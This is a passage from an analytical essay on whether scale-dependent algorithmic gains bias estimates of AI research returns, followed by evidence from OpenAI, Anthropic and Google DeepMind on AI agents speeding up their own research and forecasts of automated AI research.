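In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (late November 2026), Davidson accepted that scale dependence inflates r but argued that the effect is probably small. The size of the effect depends on how laboratories measure their progress.

Davidson gives an invented example in which a laboratory discovers a method that at first improves efficiency only 1.1-fold. After training runs grow 1,000-fold, the same method gives a fourfold gain. Using the later figure to estimate r would greatly overstate the discovery's gain at fixed compute.

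Laboratories probably compare much closer dates. Suppose, again with Davidson's invented numbers, that a laboratory trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It could calculate the year's progress in two ways:

| | At the new scale | At the old scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute 2025 algorithms would need to match the result | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
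| Efficiency gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

Davidson guesses that laboratories use the first calculation, and that rumours of 10× annual gains come from it. The second calculation is right for estimating r because it measures what the new algorithms achieve without extra training compute.

Both calculations avoid the largest error because a method that the laboratory already used in 2025 is part of the 2025 algorithms, so its growing value at larger scales does not count as new progress. The only remaining bias in the first calculation comes from the growth in compute between the two models. This bias shrinks if the laboratory measures progress every few months.

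It is less clear whether the remaining bias is small enough to ignore. The logarithm of 2.5 is 24% smaller than that of 3.3, so the correction would lower an estimated r of 1.3 to about 0.99. Davidson chose these numbers only to explain the method, but the fitted exponents described earlier allow a rough check. When compute triples, a modern transformer's advantage over a 2017-style one grows by only about 5%, while its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 53%. Davidson is right that the bias is minor if a year's progress consists of refinements like those made to the transformer since 2017, but the bias could determine whether r exceeds one if that progress includes a change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers.

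The argument is also more useful for laboratories' private figures than for published estimates, which often compare models trained many years apart. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed for the second calculation. Even this data would correct only the measurement of past progress. It would not show whether automated researchers could keep finding good methods with a fixed supply of chips for experiments.

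### Evidence from the laboratories

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how AI affects its own research. In September 2026, it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day.

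The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices. Some researchers' bills reached $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported. Agents also completed more tasks without human help, as figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) show:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
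|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large improvements in seven months, but they measure AI's contribution to particular tasks. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. The Rundown AI notes that agent-workdays measure how long agents run, without adjusting for how useful their work is. In the September data, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its usage figures because research has many other bottlenecks. People at the company still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

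Anthropic has reported progress on research judgement as well as coding. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview chose the next step in AI research better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models. Better choices could ease the experimental bottleneck by making each experiment more informative.

Google DeepMind looked for an effect of AI on its overall progress and found no significant one. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

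The next month, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark and the October finding can both be true. AI may have contributed a lot while ideas became harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Or its contribution may have grown since the October analysis. But the October finding is stronger evidence about acceleration than a remark in an interview, because it rests on a measured trend.

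Even a measured acceleration could have a cause other than feedback. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, a discussion thread with new comments in November 2026) that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Some observers credit coding agents for Anthropic's change, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Each company's trend was roughly straight before and after its one change in slope, whereas growing feedback should make the trend keep steepening. However, a gradual bend could easily be missed with only a few noisy scores.

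Forecasters have moved towards expecting stronger feedback. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much more aggressive. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development.

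The main evidence for the forecast is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast depends on the same uncertain measurements. The forecast also concerns when AI will be able to do the research. If r is below one, progress could jump when AI researchers take over and then slow down again.
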